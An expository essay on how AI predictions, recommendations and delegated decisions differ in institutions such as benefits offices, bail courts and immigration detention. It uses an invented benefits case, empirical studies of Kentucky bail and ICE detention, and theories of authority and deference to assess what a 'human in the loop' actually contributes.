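# Prediction, Recommendation and Delegation in AI-Supported Institutional Decisions, and the Limits of the Human in the Loop

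## The steps of an institutional decision and the place of the human in the loop

Public authorities and private organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems when they make decisions about individual people. A judge may consult a risk score before setting bail. Banks screen loan applications with statistical models, armed forces use software to identify possible targets, and benefits offices run programs to check claims for error or fraud. Some of these systems only make predictions, while others recommend an action or carry it out. The organisations that use them tend to respond to worries about error and unfairness by saying that a human makes the final decision. The value of this assurance depends on where in the process that person is involved, what they can see and stop, and how many cases they receive in a day.

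Unlike a private choice, an institutional decision settles a case (a particular claim, charge or application with its own file) and is made by someone whose office gives them a recognised right to decide. The person affected can also demand reasons and, if she finds them bad, appeal to someone else, such as a tribunal. Armed forces fit this pattern only in part, because the target cannot appeal before a strike, and superiors, courts or inquiries demand reasons afterwards.

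In Canada, for example, the federal government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines an administrative decision, in short, as any decision that could affect legal rights, privileges or interests. Its examples include assessing a benefit application and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to announce beforehand that a system will make the decision in whole or in part, and to give the person a meaningful explanation afterwards of how and why it was made. They must also offer recourse. The duties to explain and to offer recourse both assume that the decision has reasons that can be explained. A claimant can dispute the payroll record that produced her score of 82%, but can do little with the score alone.

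### From data to effect

A case file goes through several steps before it has consequences. For example, a benefits office that pays housing support might be handling the file of a claimant who has declared no earnings. At each step, a system could display a different kind of statement.

| Step | What it is | What a system might output |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The records that the office holds about the case | "Employer's return for March: wages of €640. Claimant's declaration: none." |
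| Prediction | A statement of how likely an outcome or fact is, which does not say what to do | "The probability that this claimant has undeclared earnings is 82%." |
| Recommendation | A proposed action: a prediction plus a judgment about the costs of the possible errors | "Suspend this claim." |
| Decision | The adoption of one course of action by whoever has the authority to adopt it | "The office suspends this claim from 1 May." |
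| Execution | The step that gives the decision its effect | "Payment order for 1 May cancelled." |

The step from "82%" to "suspend" requires a judgement, which the records do not contain, about whether it is worse to cut off an honest claimant or to go on paying a dishonest one. The step from recommendation to decision adds authority but does not necessarily add information, since the officer who adopts the recommendation may know only what she read in the system's output. Execution has its own row because the harm occurs at that step, when the payment stops and the landlord notices. The interval between the decision and the cancelled order is the last easy opportunity to catch a mistake (the €640 may belong to another person of the same name).

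Descriptions of AI in organisations often merge these later steps. According to *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026), current applications tend to follow a pattern of data, prediction and action, with no systematic place for authority, execution or accountability. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) distinguish the steps as prediction ≠ recommendation ≠ decision ≠ execution, though they offer this as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy.

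Official usage follows nearly the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are non-binding guidance on the EU's AI Act, treat a prediction as an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation can be a potential decision, such as which candidate to hire, that people then evaluate. The Commission adds, "If these recommendations are automatically applied, they become decisions." It is classifying software outputs, so by "decision" it means a choice that a system makes with no human intervention. In an institution, the word must also cover people's choices and leave open the question of who had the right to make them.

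The same software can occupy different steps in different offices. Suppose three offices buy the model that produced the 82%. In the first, an officer sees the figure as one item in the file. The second has set a threshold, and its officers see the word "suspend". In the third, the software cancels the payment overnight and the claimant learns of it from a letter. The offices differ in the settings around the model, its connection to the payment system and their rules about who may do what. The supplier's term "decision support" therefore describes the product's use in the first two offices but not in the third.

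*From Tool to Agent* (2026), which draws on workers' accounts from three domains, finds that systems already in use differ in how much authority they have over decisions. Clinical systems suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies, and clinicians kept the final decision. Elsewhere the system had authority over the consequential decision, and workers had to explain it to customers. In the management cases the output served as the default directive, and one worker described the recommendation as "the starting point" for professional judgment. What counts as delegation, the practice of letting another party settle a matter, cannot be determined from an organisation chart.

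A case passes down the chain more than once. Under the Canadian guide, opening an investigation is itself a decision, and the investigation's findings become data for the next one. The Government of Canada therefore treats a decision as partially automated if a system makes one determination in a series, or only produces a score or summary for the officer, even where the officer makes the final decision. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives an example from social networks. Software determines which posts look suspect, and which of those to remove at once and which to send to a content moderator. However good the moderator's judgment is, it applies only to the posts that the software sends her.

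### In, on and over the loop

A person in such a process is usually described as "in the loop" if they must act or approve before each output takes effect, and "on the loop" if they supervise a system that proceeds unless they intervene. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) draws much the same distinction, between people whom the designers build into the system's operating cycle and supervisors who step in only when necessary.

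A process has a human in the loop if work stops when the officer goes home early, and a human on the loop if it continues. Either default can cause harm. If a new claim needs approval before the first payment, a family goes without money until an officer reviews it. If suspensions take effect unless an officer objects, a family loses money when no one reviews the case in time to object.

A human over the loop decides which kinds of claim the system may process, sets the threshold at which it proposes suspension, studies samples of finished cases and can withdraw the system altogether, but does not handle individual cases. Writers use this third term less consistently than the first two. It differs from "out of the loop" and "off the loop", which usually mean that no person takes part in the process.

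All these labels have the weakness that they depend on where one draws the loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) illustrates this with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and distance from the car ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver is in the loop, because she steers and switches the device on and off. If the process is only managing speed and distance, the same driver is monitoring a machine and is on the loop. Similarly, suppose a supervisor in the benefits office releases each day's batch of suspensions with one click. She is in the loop for the batch as a whole, since nothing happens without her, but for any single claim in it, the system has proceeded and she has not intervened.

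DiNapoli goes further and wants the US Department of Defense to drop the vocabulary, partly because it sets no minimum quality for the human's involvement. This criticism is right about the terms on their own, but they remain usable if whoever applies them also specifies which output needs approval and what happens when nobody responds. Even then, they describe only how the review is arranged, not its quality. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), asks that at least one person not only have a place in the process but also actively monitor the system, evaluate its decisions and be able to intervene.

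### Three origins of the phrase

Part of the confusion over the term "human in the loop" comes from its history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The human has a different job in each.

In control engineering, the loop was a real circuit in which sensors sent readings to a controller, the controller sent commands to a motor or a rudder, and the sensors measured the result. M. J. Pedelty's 1965 review of AI for NASA, which DiNapoli cites, already divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems that included one. As automation took over more of the flying, researchers asked what was left for the pilot. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the vocabulary through this research. It cites Billings's 1991 account of "management by consent", an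 approach that requires the pilot's involvement and so preserves some awareness of what the aircraft is doing. When Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about poor "out-of-the-loop" performance, they chiefly meant that an operator had lost track of the situation. In this tradition, a person must stay alert through long periods in which nothing goes wrong and have the skill to take over when something does.

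In the debate about weapons, "human in the loop" came to mean that a weapon needs a human's permission to use force. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) reserved "in the loop" for weapons that use force only on a human command, and applied "on the loop" to those that select targets and fire under an operator who can override them. It also warned that a weapon with a human on the loop is effectively out of the loop when supervision is very limited, a caution that applies well beyond weapons. The *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), matched these terms to the official American ones. In the current version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), a "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An "operator-supervised autonomous" weapon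 selects and engages targets by itself, but an operator can intervene and stop the engagement.

The person who authorises force has to judge whether a particular act against a particular target is lawful and right, not just watch the equipment. Yet the Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets and point them out to the operator, as long as the operator controls the selection. The operator, like the content moderator, may therefore be choosing from a list that software drew up.

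"Human in the loop" has its least supervisory meaning in machine learning, where models are built from examples. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) mentions workers who label training data and ordinary users who help improve a filter by marking emails as spam. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) sorts its field by stages such as data annotation and model training, and describes much of the earlier reviewing as coming from hardware and robotics. Someone who labels data needs to be accurate and consistent over many examples, but has no say in what happens to the person behind any one of them and usually isn't expected to. Wilson and colleagues state that designers do not build learning loops to provide oversight. An organisation that cites its human labellers as proof of human control is confusing labelling with oversight.

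In a benefits office, one officer can have all three jobs. When she sees "suspend", she has to notice if the system has gone wrong, as a pilot would, and authorise an act that may cause someone to lose their home. Her click may also go into a database that engineers use to train the next version, and the database will record it as agreement even if she clicked in haste. Mitchell and colleagues see the same combination among users of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks and ask their users for approval along the way. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) urges regulators to decide which of the many possible roles a person should play before putting that person in the loop.

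Wilson and colleagues would prefer to stop using the loop metaphor for decision systems. A robot's controller sends instructions back to the machine whose sensors informed it, whereas an institution does not routinely report a decision about a claimant to the sources of its data. The employer who misreported the €640 may never learn what followed. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish a control loop, in which the person's response changes what happens, from an information loop, in which the person is only kept informed. The phrase "in the loop" blurs the two. Coworkers who promise to keep someone in the loop mean only the second. An officer who is notified of every suspension only after the payment has stopped is in an information loop and cannot prevent any of the suspensions.

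### The benefits office in numbers

The figures for the benefits office are invented, because real offices differ too much for one of them to serve as a standard case. The office processes 1,000 claims a day. For each claim, the system recommends "pay" or "suspend", and a reviewer must approve or replace the recommendation before the office acts, which puts a human in the loop. The system is wrong in 5% of its recommendations, or 50 a day. "Wrong" means that a competent officer with the full file and enough time would have chosen the other course. Five reviewers work six hours each, a total of 30 hours a day.

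Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the known human tendency to follow an automated output against available evidence, or to miss what it fails to flag. For example, a reviewer might approve "suspend" despite having the payslip that refutes it in front of her, or approve "pay" without noticing a forged tenancy agreement because no warning appeared.

The invented figures do not specify how many of the 50 errors involve cutting off eligible claimants and how many involve continuing to pay ineligible ones. The reviewers do not know this split, and they cannot tell from the screen which 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong.

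## How a prediction is turned into a recommendation

The benefits office's model produces a probability for each claim, but the reviewer's screen shows only "pay" or "suspend". Someone has to set the probability above which the system recommends suspension. Decision theory offers a standard way to choose that threshold, by weighing the harm of wrongly suspending a claim against the harm of wrongly paying one.

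### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that a claimant has undeclared earnings. If the office suspends a claimant who has none, the cost is C(wrongful action), which includes unpaid rent and perhaps an appeal. If it pays a claimant who has undeclared earnings, the cost is C(missed case), mostly the overpaid money and the work of recovering it. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing.

Suspending turns out to be wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost, meaning the average over many claims with the same score, is (1 − p) × C(wrongful action). Paying turns out to be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(missed case). Suspension is the cheaper course when

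(1 − p) × C(wrongful action) < p × C(missed case)

and solving this for p gives a threshold, p*:

p* = C(wrongful action) / (C(wrongful action) + C(missed case))

The system should recommend suspension when p is above p*, and payment when it is below.

Suppose a claim has a score of 0.6. If a wrongful suspension is four times as bad as a missed overpayment, the threshold p* is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8, and the advice is "pay". If the two mistakes are equally bad, p* is 0.5 and the advice is "suspend".

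The recommendation is to pay the claim, even though the claimant more likely than not has undeclared earnings. Suspending 100 claims with this score would stop 60 overpayments but cut off 40 honest claimants. If one wrongful suspension is treated as being as bad as four missed overpayments, the 40 wrongful suspensions are as bad as 160 missed overpayments, which outweighs the 60 overpayments stopped.

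Only the relative seriousness of the two errors matters, so the office has to decide how many missed overpayments it would accept to avoid one wrongful suspension. It does not have to put a price in euros on an eviction. The table shows the results of several answers for this claim and for the claimant from the previous section, whose score was 82%.

| Cost of a wrongful suspension, relative to a missed overpayment | p* | Advice at 0.60 | Advice at 0.82 |
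|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 0.2 | Suspend | Suspend |
| Equal | 0.5 | Suspend | Suspend |
| Four times | 0.8 | Pay | Suspend |
| Nine times | 0.9 | Pay | Pay |

The rule works only if the scores match actual frequencies, so that about 60 of every 100 claims scored 0.6 involve undeclared earnings. A model that meets this condition in one place can fail it in another. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of systems that make decisions about people by forecasting their future, gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool for American courts. Its developers used 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some of the places that adopted the tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in those data, and thresholds that assumed the higher rate led to too many detentions.

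The rule also assumes that there are only two options and that a mistake is equally harmful whoever suffers it. The office could instead write to the claimant and ask for a payslip, which may well be better than paying or suspending when the score is 0.6. A month without housing support also does much more harm to a family with no savings than to one with some.

### Who sets the costs

One prediction can support opposite recommendations, depending on how much weight each type of error gets, so whoever sets those weights makes a policy choice. Often this choice is not made openly. A supplier that ships its product with the threshold at 0.5 has treated the two errors as equally bad, even if no one there discussed it. Wang and colleagues write that most applications of this kind have no agreed way to weigh the two types of error, and that government agencies which buy such systems often fail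 to notice that they are handing policymaking to the developers.

The harm from a wrong decision may also fall on someone other than the person who weighs it. *Categorizing Algorithmic Recommendations* (Fabbri and Salgado) classifies recommendations by who decides whether to follow them and who bears the consequences. A viewer choosing whether to watch a suggested video does both. When a judge consults a reoffending score, the judge decides and the defendant bears the consequences. A benefits office that counts only its own budget will set C(missed case) high and C(wrongful action) low, because most of the harm from a wrongful suspension falls on the claimant and her landlord. These values will lead to recommendations to suspend benefits at quite low probabilities, and the model's accuracy figures will not show why.

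### What accuracy leaves out

Better data can make the predicted probability p more accurate, but it can't determine where the office should set the threshold p*. Even an accurate model may predict something other than what the office needs to know, and acting on its prediction may not help.

A model learns to predict what its training records contain, which may differ from what the institution cares about. Wang and colleagues call the first the target and the second the construct. For example, courts want to know whether a defendant will commit a crime, but the available records show arrests, and heavier policing of Black people biases those records against them. Wang and colleagues also discuss ImpactPro, a system that the health company Optum developed to choose patients for extra care. The construct was healthcare needs, but the target was healthcare costs, which understate the needs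 of patients with worse access to care.

In the benefits office, the target might be "an investigator found undeclared earnings". Claims that nobody investigated could then enter the training data as honest ones, and the model would partly learn where investigators used to look. Testing it on more records of the same kind would not expose the problem, because those records would contain the same error. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) therefore borrows from validity theory, the social-science study of whether a measure captures what it is supposed to capture. It proposes questions for people deciding whether a predictive tool suits a task at all.

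Even a correct forecast of the right outcome does not show what an intervention would change. Wang and colleagues describe a student who is very likely to drop out, as a model correctly predicts, because she plans to move to another city. Extra tutoring would do little for her but more for a student with a lower predicted risk who is struggling with the coursework. A decision can also change the outcome the model predicted. A higher bail amount can make reoffending more likely, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower less able to repay.

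Suspending a claim cannot change whether the claimant failed to declare past earnings, but the office still needs to know what the suspension would achieve. It cannot tell from a score of 0.6 whether suspension would lead the claimant to repay the money or cause her to fall into rent arrears and need emergency housing, or whether she would have corrected her declaration after a reminder. C(wrongful action) and C(missed case) both depend on such effects. Estimating them requires different evidence, ideally from an experiment that treats similar claims in different ways and compares the results.

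Some economists think this difficulty is less common than it sounds. As Wang and colleagues describe the argument, Kleinberg and colleagues hold that many policy problems resemble the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one does not affect the rain, so the decision requires only a good forecast. Wang and colleagues reject this argument. In their own analysis, they found no such cases, and many in which choosing the best intervention clearly required knowledge of cause and effect.

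*Against Predictive Optimization* criticizes these systems for more than the two gaps. It defines "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals in order to make decisions about them. The benefits office falls just outside this definition because it predicts a present fact. The paper collects 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examines eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring and child protection. It finds at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight, and concludes that such systems should be considered illegitimate unless the developer can show otherwise.

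The evidence is better support for demanding justification than for claiming that the flaws are universal. Wang and colleagues chose the eight systems because their consequences were severe and institutions used them widely. Many of the findings rest on evidence from similar systems or on their own analysis, partly because companies disclose little. They also accept that low-stakes uses, such as choosing who sees a travel advertisement, are much less objectionable.

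All four later joined a larger group that takes a more experimental approach. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) treat introducing a predictive system as a policy intervention, whose effects researchers should measure like those of any other policy. The results they collect are mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, although a trial of the whole programme cannot show how much the predictions contributed. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested little or no effect.

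Predicting the effect of the intervention instead of the outcome is not enough either. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it. Liu and colleagues also cite a more optimistic argument by Ludwig and colleagues that public spending on algorithmic support can have an infinite return, meaning that the tool saves the government at least as much as it costs, partly because one jurisdiction can reuse what another has built. Such a return depends on the tool also changing outcomes in the jurisdiction that reuses it.

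### Kentucky: advice added to a known risk level

The caseworkers who ignored their tool raise the question of whether recommendations affect decisions at all. If a recommendation only conveyed a prediction, it should not change the decisions of someone who already had that prediction. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) tests this using a change in Kentucky's bail law. The data come from 2011 to 2013 and the tool was a simple checklist, so the study is evidence more about how judges respond to advice than about current AI.

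After an arrest in Kentucky, a pretrial officer employed by the court interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and phoned a judge, who set bail within a few minutes. The judge could set money bail, which the defendant must post to leave jail, or what Albright calls lenient bail, which requires no money. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a later Kentucky case in which the judge set bail at $7,500. The defendant could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

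The risk score estimated how likely the defendant was to miss a court date or be rearrested. It was based on twelve yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24 points. For example, a charge for a new offense while another case was pending added 7 points. Officers told judges only the risk level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges set lenient bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the way the scores were calculated did not change. A judge who disagreed with the recommendation only had to give a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

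Setting the cut-off between 13 and 14 points was a policy choice. About 90% of cases fell below it, although judges had set lenient bail in only 32% of cases before the law. Albright calculates that a cut-off in line with the judges' existing practice would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4. Kentucky's legislators wanted fewer people in jail, but a legislature that wanted more money bail could have used the same predictions with a cut-off of 2. Albright makes a similar point about a well-known estimate that release decisions by algorithm could reduce jail populations by 42% without raising crime. The predictions rank defendants by risk, but someone still has to decide how many of them to jail.

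To measure the effect of the advice, Albright first used differences-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. The new recommendation was given for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants but not for high-risk defendants. After the law took effect, the rate of lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50% from the starting rate of 31%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the law, but the comparison includes less than three months of that period because officers had calculated the score differently until March 2011.

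Her other method, differences-in-discontinuities, concentrates on cases near the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points pose nearly the same risk, but the recommendation covered only those with 13. After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. Part of this gap had other causes. Judges heard "moderate" for defendants below the line and "high" for those above it, and those above were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of about 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

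These raw figures are upper bounds because the law also began requiring officers and judges to discuss the risk level at the same time, which had previously been optional. Where a judge heard the level for the first time, some of the increase in lenient bail may have come from the prediction, and the raw figures would wrongly include that part in the recommendation's effect.

Albright estimated how often this happened by looking at the line between 5 and 6 points. There the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation is the same on both sides. The gap in lenient bail at this line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. Judges had therefore responded to the label about 80% as strongly before the law as they did once officers had to mention it, which Albright takes to mean that they had used risk levels in about 80% of cases. The remaining 20% could have inflated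 the raw estimate. If L is the effect of hearing "moderate" instead of "high", the effect of the recommendation alone is

6.2 − 0.2 × L percentage points.

Albright calculates from the gap that existed before the law that L lies between 0 and 8.1 points. The recommendation therefore raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%, for cases close to the cut-off. This calculation assumes that judges had used risk levels equally often near both lines. The range reflects only the uncertainty about L, not the statistical error in the underlying estimates.

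A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk points. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk, so the label added little or no information. Yet the rate of lenient bail for this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%.

Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the blame a judge would face for a visible mistake. The public can see the error when a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, but nobody can know whether a person kept in jail would have caused trouble if released. Judges who worry about blame therefore have a reason to be harsh. When the legislature has recommended release, however, it shares the blame if the person is rearrested.

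Her model expresses this as a threshold rule based on the consequences for the judge. The judge sets money bail if the chance of misconduct after a lenient decision, multiplied by the blame for it, exceeds the chance that money bail leads to detention, multiplied by the downside to the judge of detaining someone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 0.3 and the blame is 4, which gives 1.2. Money bail leads to detention half the time, with a downside of 2, which gives 1.0, so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 3 but leaves the judge's estimate of the risk at 0.3, the first product falls to 0.9 and the judge chooses lenient bail.

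The results fit this account but do not prove it. The court data do not record what judges were thinking or what officers told them on the telephone. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature's wishes, or because agreeing was slightly easier than giving a reason. Albright offers anecdotes that support the account. In New York City, judges told their courtrooms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man freed on low bail went on to kill, and critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Albright's design largely rules out the possibility that the judges simply learned something new about the defendants' risk.

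But even after the law, judges required money bail or detention in about half of the cases where the recommendation was lenient bail.

### Immigration detention: a recommendation removed

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains people for possible deportation, made a change in the opposite direction on 5 June 2017. The risk assessment tool its officers used could previously recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, and ICE removed the option to recommend release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* includes an explanation from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. The department said the change was made to bring the tool into line with an executive order on border security, and did not claim that the people in custody had become more dangerous.

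Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions from just before and just after that date. Releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. Officers could still release people against the tool's advice, but they did so only slightly more often than before, even though the tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Supervisors were also more likely than before to overrule these releases. Hausman concludes that ICE had changed its policy by changing its software, and suggests that agencies should make such changes as openly as other policy changes.

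The fall in releases cannot be attributed to the missing recommendation alone. ICE also changed how the tool scored flight risk, so officers received different predictions as well as different advice, and Hausman states that he cannot measure how much each contributed. The new version also referred two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, which changed who made some decisions. Kentucky's judges, by contrast, received the same risk levels before and after the law. They were also independent, whereas ICE officers answer to the agency that rewrote the tool and may have read the tool's advice as an instruction. Before June 2017, ICE officers had overridden well over half of the tool's recommendations to release someone and almost none of its recommendations to detain.

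## When following advice amounts to delegating the decision

After June 2017, ICE officers could still release people against the tool's advice, but the share they released fell by half. The right to decide does not guarantee control over the outcome. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which introduced what is now economists' standard model of this difference, calls the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control over them, and a country's president has real authority over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

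### Approval without knowledge

In the model, a principal (the boss) and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows which projects are good. Both investigate. The subordinate learns what every project is worth with probability e, and the principal does with probability E. The subordinate then proposes the project he likes best, which may not be the best one for the principal. She can always overrule him.

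If the principal is informed, she picks her own favourite and has both formal and real authority. If only the subordinate is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e, she approves his proposal, because it probably does her some good and a blind choice could be much worse. He then has real authority without formal authority. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead.

In the benefits office, the reviewer is in the principal's position and the system in the subordinate's. Suppose E is 0.12, because the five reviewers have time to examine only about that share of the claims properly. The system makes a recommendation on every claim, so e is 1, and the share of claims that it settles is

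(1 − 0.12) × 1 = 0.88, or 88%.

The reviewers may still replace any of the 1,000 recommendations, and the office's formal powers would be the same if E were 1. The system settles at most 88% of the claims. If it made no recommendation on a fifth of them, it would settle 0.88 × 0.8, or about 70%.

This result holds only if the principal would rather approve a proposal she knows nothing about than do nothing. That is plausible for new claims, since the system is usually right and a family waiting for its first payment gains nothing if its claim stays undecided. It is less plausible for suspensions, where doing nothing means the family keeps receiving its money. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some proposals would harm the principal, she keeps some control even when uninformed, because she can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate shows her evidence that rules the harmful ones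 out. A reviewer could, for instance, reject every suspension that arrives without proof that the wages belong to this claimant. She must be able to check the evidence quickly, because an explanation she has to take on trust would not rule out a harmful proposal.

The model also assumes that an informed principal knows the value of every option. A reviewer whose screen offers only "pay" and "suspend" might study a claim for an hour and never consider writing to the claimant. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI decision-support system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers keep the formal sign-off. The system may therefore influence decisions on some of the 12% of claims that reviewers do examine.

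The model is also limited to two parties, the principal and the subordinate. It evaluates delegation by their gains and losses and leaves out the claimant's.

### How software differs from an employee

Much of Aghion and Tirole's case for letting subordinates decide concerns motivation. A boss who intervenes less loses some control, but her staff put more effort into finding good projects because they expect to see them carried out. In the model, a firm even does best to give a manager more subordinates than she can comfortably supervise, since an overloaded manager has to leave people alone. Overloaded reviewers in the benefits office also lose control, but the office gets no extra initiative, because a program does not work harder when nobody checks it.

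The person's effort can still change. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model so that the AI works on the principal's side and the human is the subordinate. Only the human finds effort burdensome, and the human works less as the AI improves. Under the paper's simplest formula, a human who wants exactly what the organisation wants, and who works alone, always finds the best option. If the organisation adds an AI that finds it half the time, the human's effort falls by half, and together they find it only three times in four. An organisation may therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or none. The numbers are only illustrative, since no real officer is perfect when working alone, but the example shows how adding a second decision-maker can fail to add a second check, because the first may put in less effort.

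Employees' interest in protecting their careers and comfort may also bias their proposals. A program has no such interest, but its recommendations reflect the priorities of the people who configured it. When reviewers approve those recommendations without examining them, whoever set the program's threshold has more real authority than the program itself.

Finally, an uninformed subordinate in the model admits his ignorance and recommends doing nothing. The benefits office's system displays "pay" or "suspend" for every claim, including claims unlike any in its training data.

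### Advice as evidence and advice as a replacement for judgement

An officer can treat the recommendation "suspend" as evidence to consider with whatever else she knows, or she can let it replace her own weighing of the case. The philosopher Joseph Raz built his theory of authority around this kind of replacement. In *The Problem of Authority*, he describes his subject as the possible justification of subjecting one's will to someone else's.

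The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes theoretical authorities, who give people reasons to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, from practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to do something. In Raz's account, a directive gives people a "pre-emptive" reason, which combines a reason to act as directed with a reason not to act on the other considerations for or against the action.

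Suppose the threshold is 80% and the claimant's score of 82% produces the advice "suspend". The officer finds a letter in the file suggesting that the wages belong to another person with the same name. Such a letter is ten times as likely to turn up if the claimant is honest as if she is not. An officer who treats the advice as evidence starts from odds of 82 to 18, or about 4.6 to 1, that the claimant has undeclared earnings. The letter divides these odds by ten, to about 0.46 to 1, a probability of 31%, so the officer pays the claim. An officer who lets the advice replace her own judgment sets the letter aside and suspends the claim.

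But it can be reasonable to let the score replace the officer's own judgment. The score already takes the employer's return into account, so an officer who reads the return, becomes more suspicious and raises her estimate above 82% has counted the same record twice. A pre-emptive reason can also have a limited scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a manager's instruction might displace an employee's view of what is efficient but not her objection that the task is dangerous. Similarly, the score could replace the officer's own reading of the records the model used and leave her free to weigh the letter, which the model did not use.

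#### When deference is reasonable

Raz's main test, the "normal justification thesis", is whether people are likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following the authority than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Suppose a hurried officer judging alone would be wrong in 20% of claims and the system in 5%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In a day's 1,000 claims, they would disagree on 230, and the system would be right in 190 of those and the officer in 40. If she followed her own judgement every time, the office would make 200 mistakes a day, compared with 50 if she always followed the system. A conscientious officer who knew these figures would have good reason to defer.

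Xu (2024) reaches a related conclusion in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, which models an organisation that either acts on a prediction or passes the case to a person who knows more but has different priorities. Passing the case on helps only if what the person knows could lead her to either decision, and the organisation would agree with whichever she made if it knew the same.

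Suppose a claim scores 0.75, and the threshold for suspending it is 0.8 for the office but 0.6 for the officer. If a phone call to the employer could move the probability to 0.5 or to 0.9, the office and the officer would agree in either case, and her involvement is useful. If the call could move it only to 0.70 or 0.78, the officer would suspend the claim in both cases and the office would want to pay in both. Requiring her decision would then make the outcome worse by the office's standard. Xu concludes that a mandatory human in the loop can do harm unless the organisation deals with such differences in priorities.

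#### Objections to deference

Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher, rejected obedience of this kind because he thought a rational person must always act on her own moral assessment. Raz answers that people who insist on their own judgement can end up acting worse. People who follow a rule can ignore most possible exceptions and depart from it only in clear cases. So an officer could accept most recommendations and still stop when the name on the payslip is wrong.

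It is also hard for the officer to know whether deference is justified. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about an authority's legitimacy, a condition Placani criticises in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Knowing that the system has an overall error rate of 5% is not enough for the officer to judge whether to defer on the claim in front of her, because the system might be wrong in 1% of ordinary claims and 30% of claims from self-employed people.

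An official may also owe the person affected an independent judgement. Raz accepts that his test does not justify authority where deciding for oneself matters more than getting the best result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives private examples, such as choosing one's friends or a present for a parent. Extending this exception to officials requires a further argument, because they are making decisions about other people's lives. The claimant may lose her home, and she never agreed to rely on the software.

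If an office owes a claimant a hearing by someone who considers her explanation, an officer who defers to the model fails her even when the result is correct. But if the office owes her only the most accurate decision available, deferring serves her better than a hurried second opinion. Error rates cannot settle which view is right, because the disagreement is about whether a claimant is entitled to independent judgement itself or only to the correct decisions it helps produce. On either view, the officer must examine the case when the claimant has supplied facts that the model never received.

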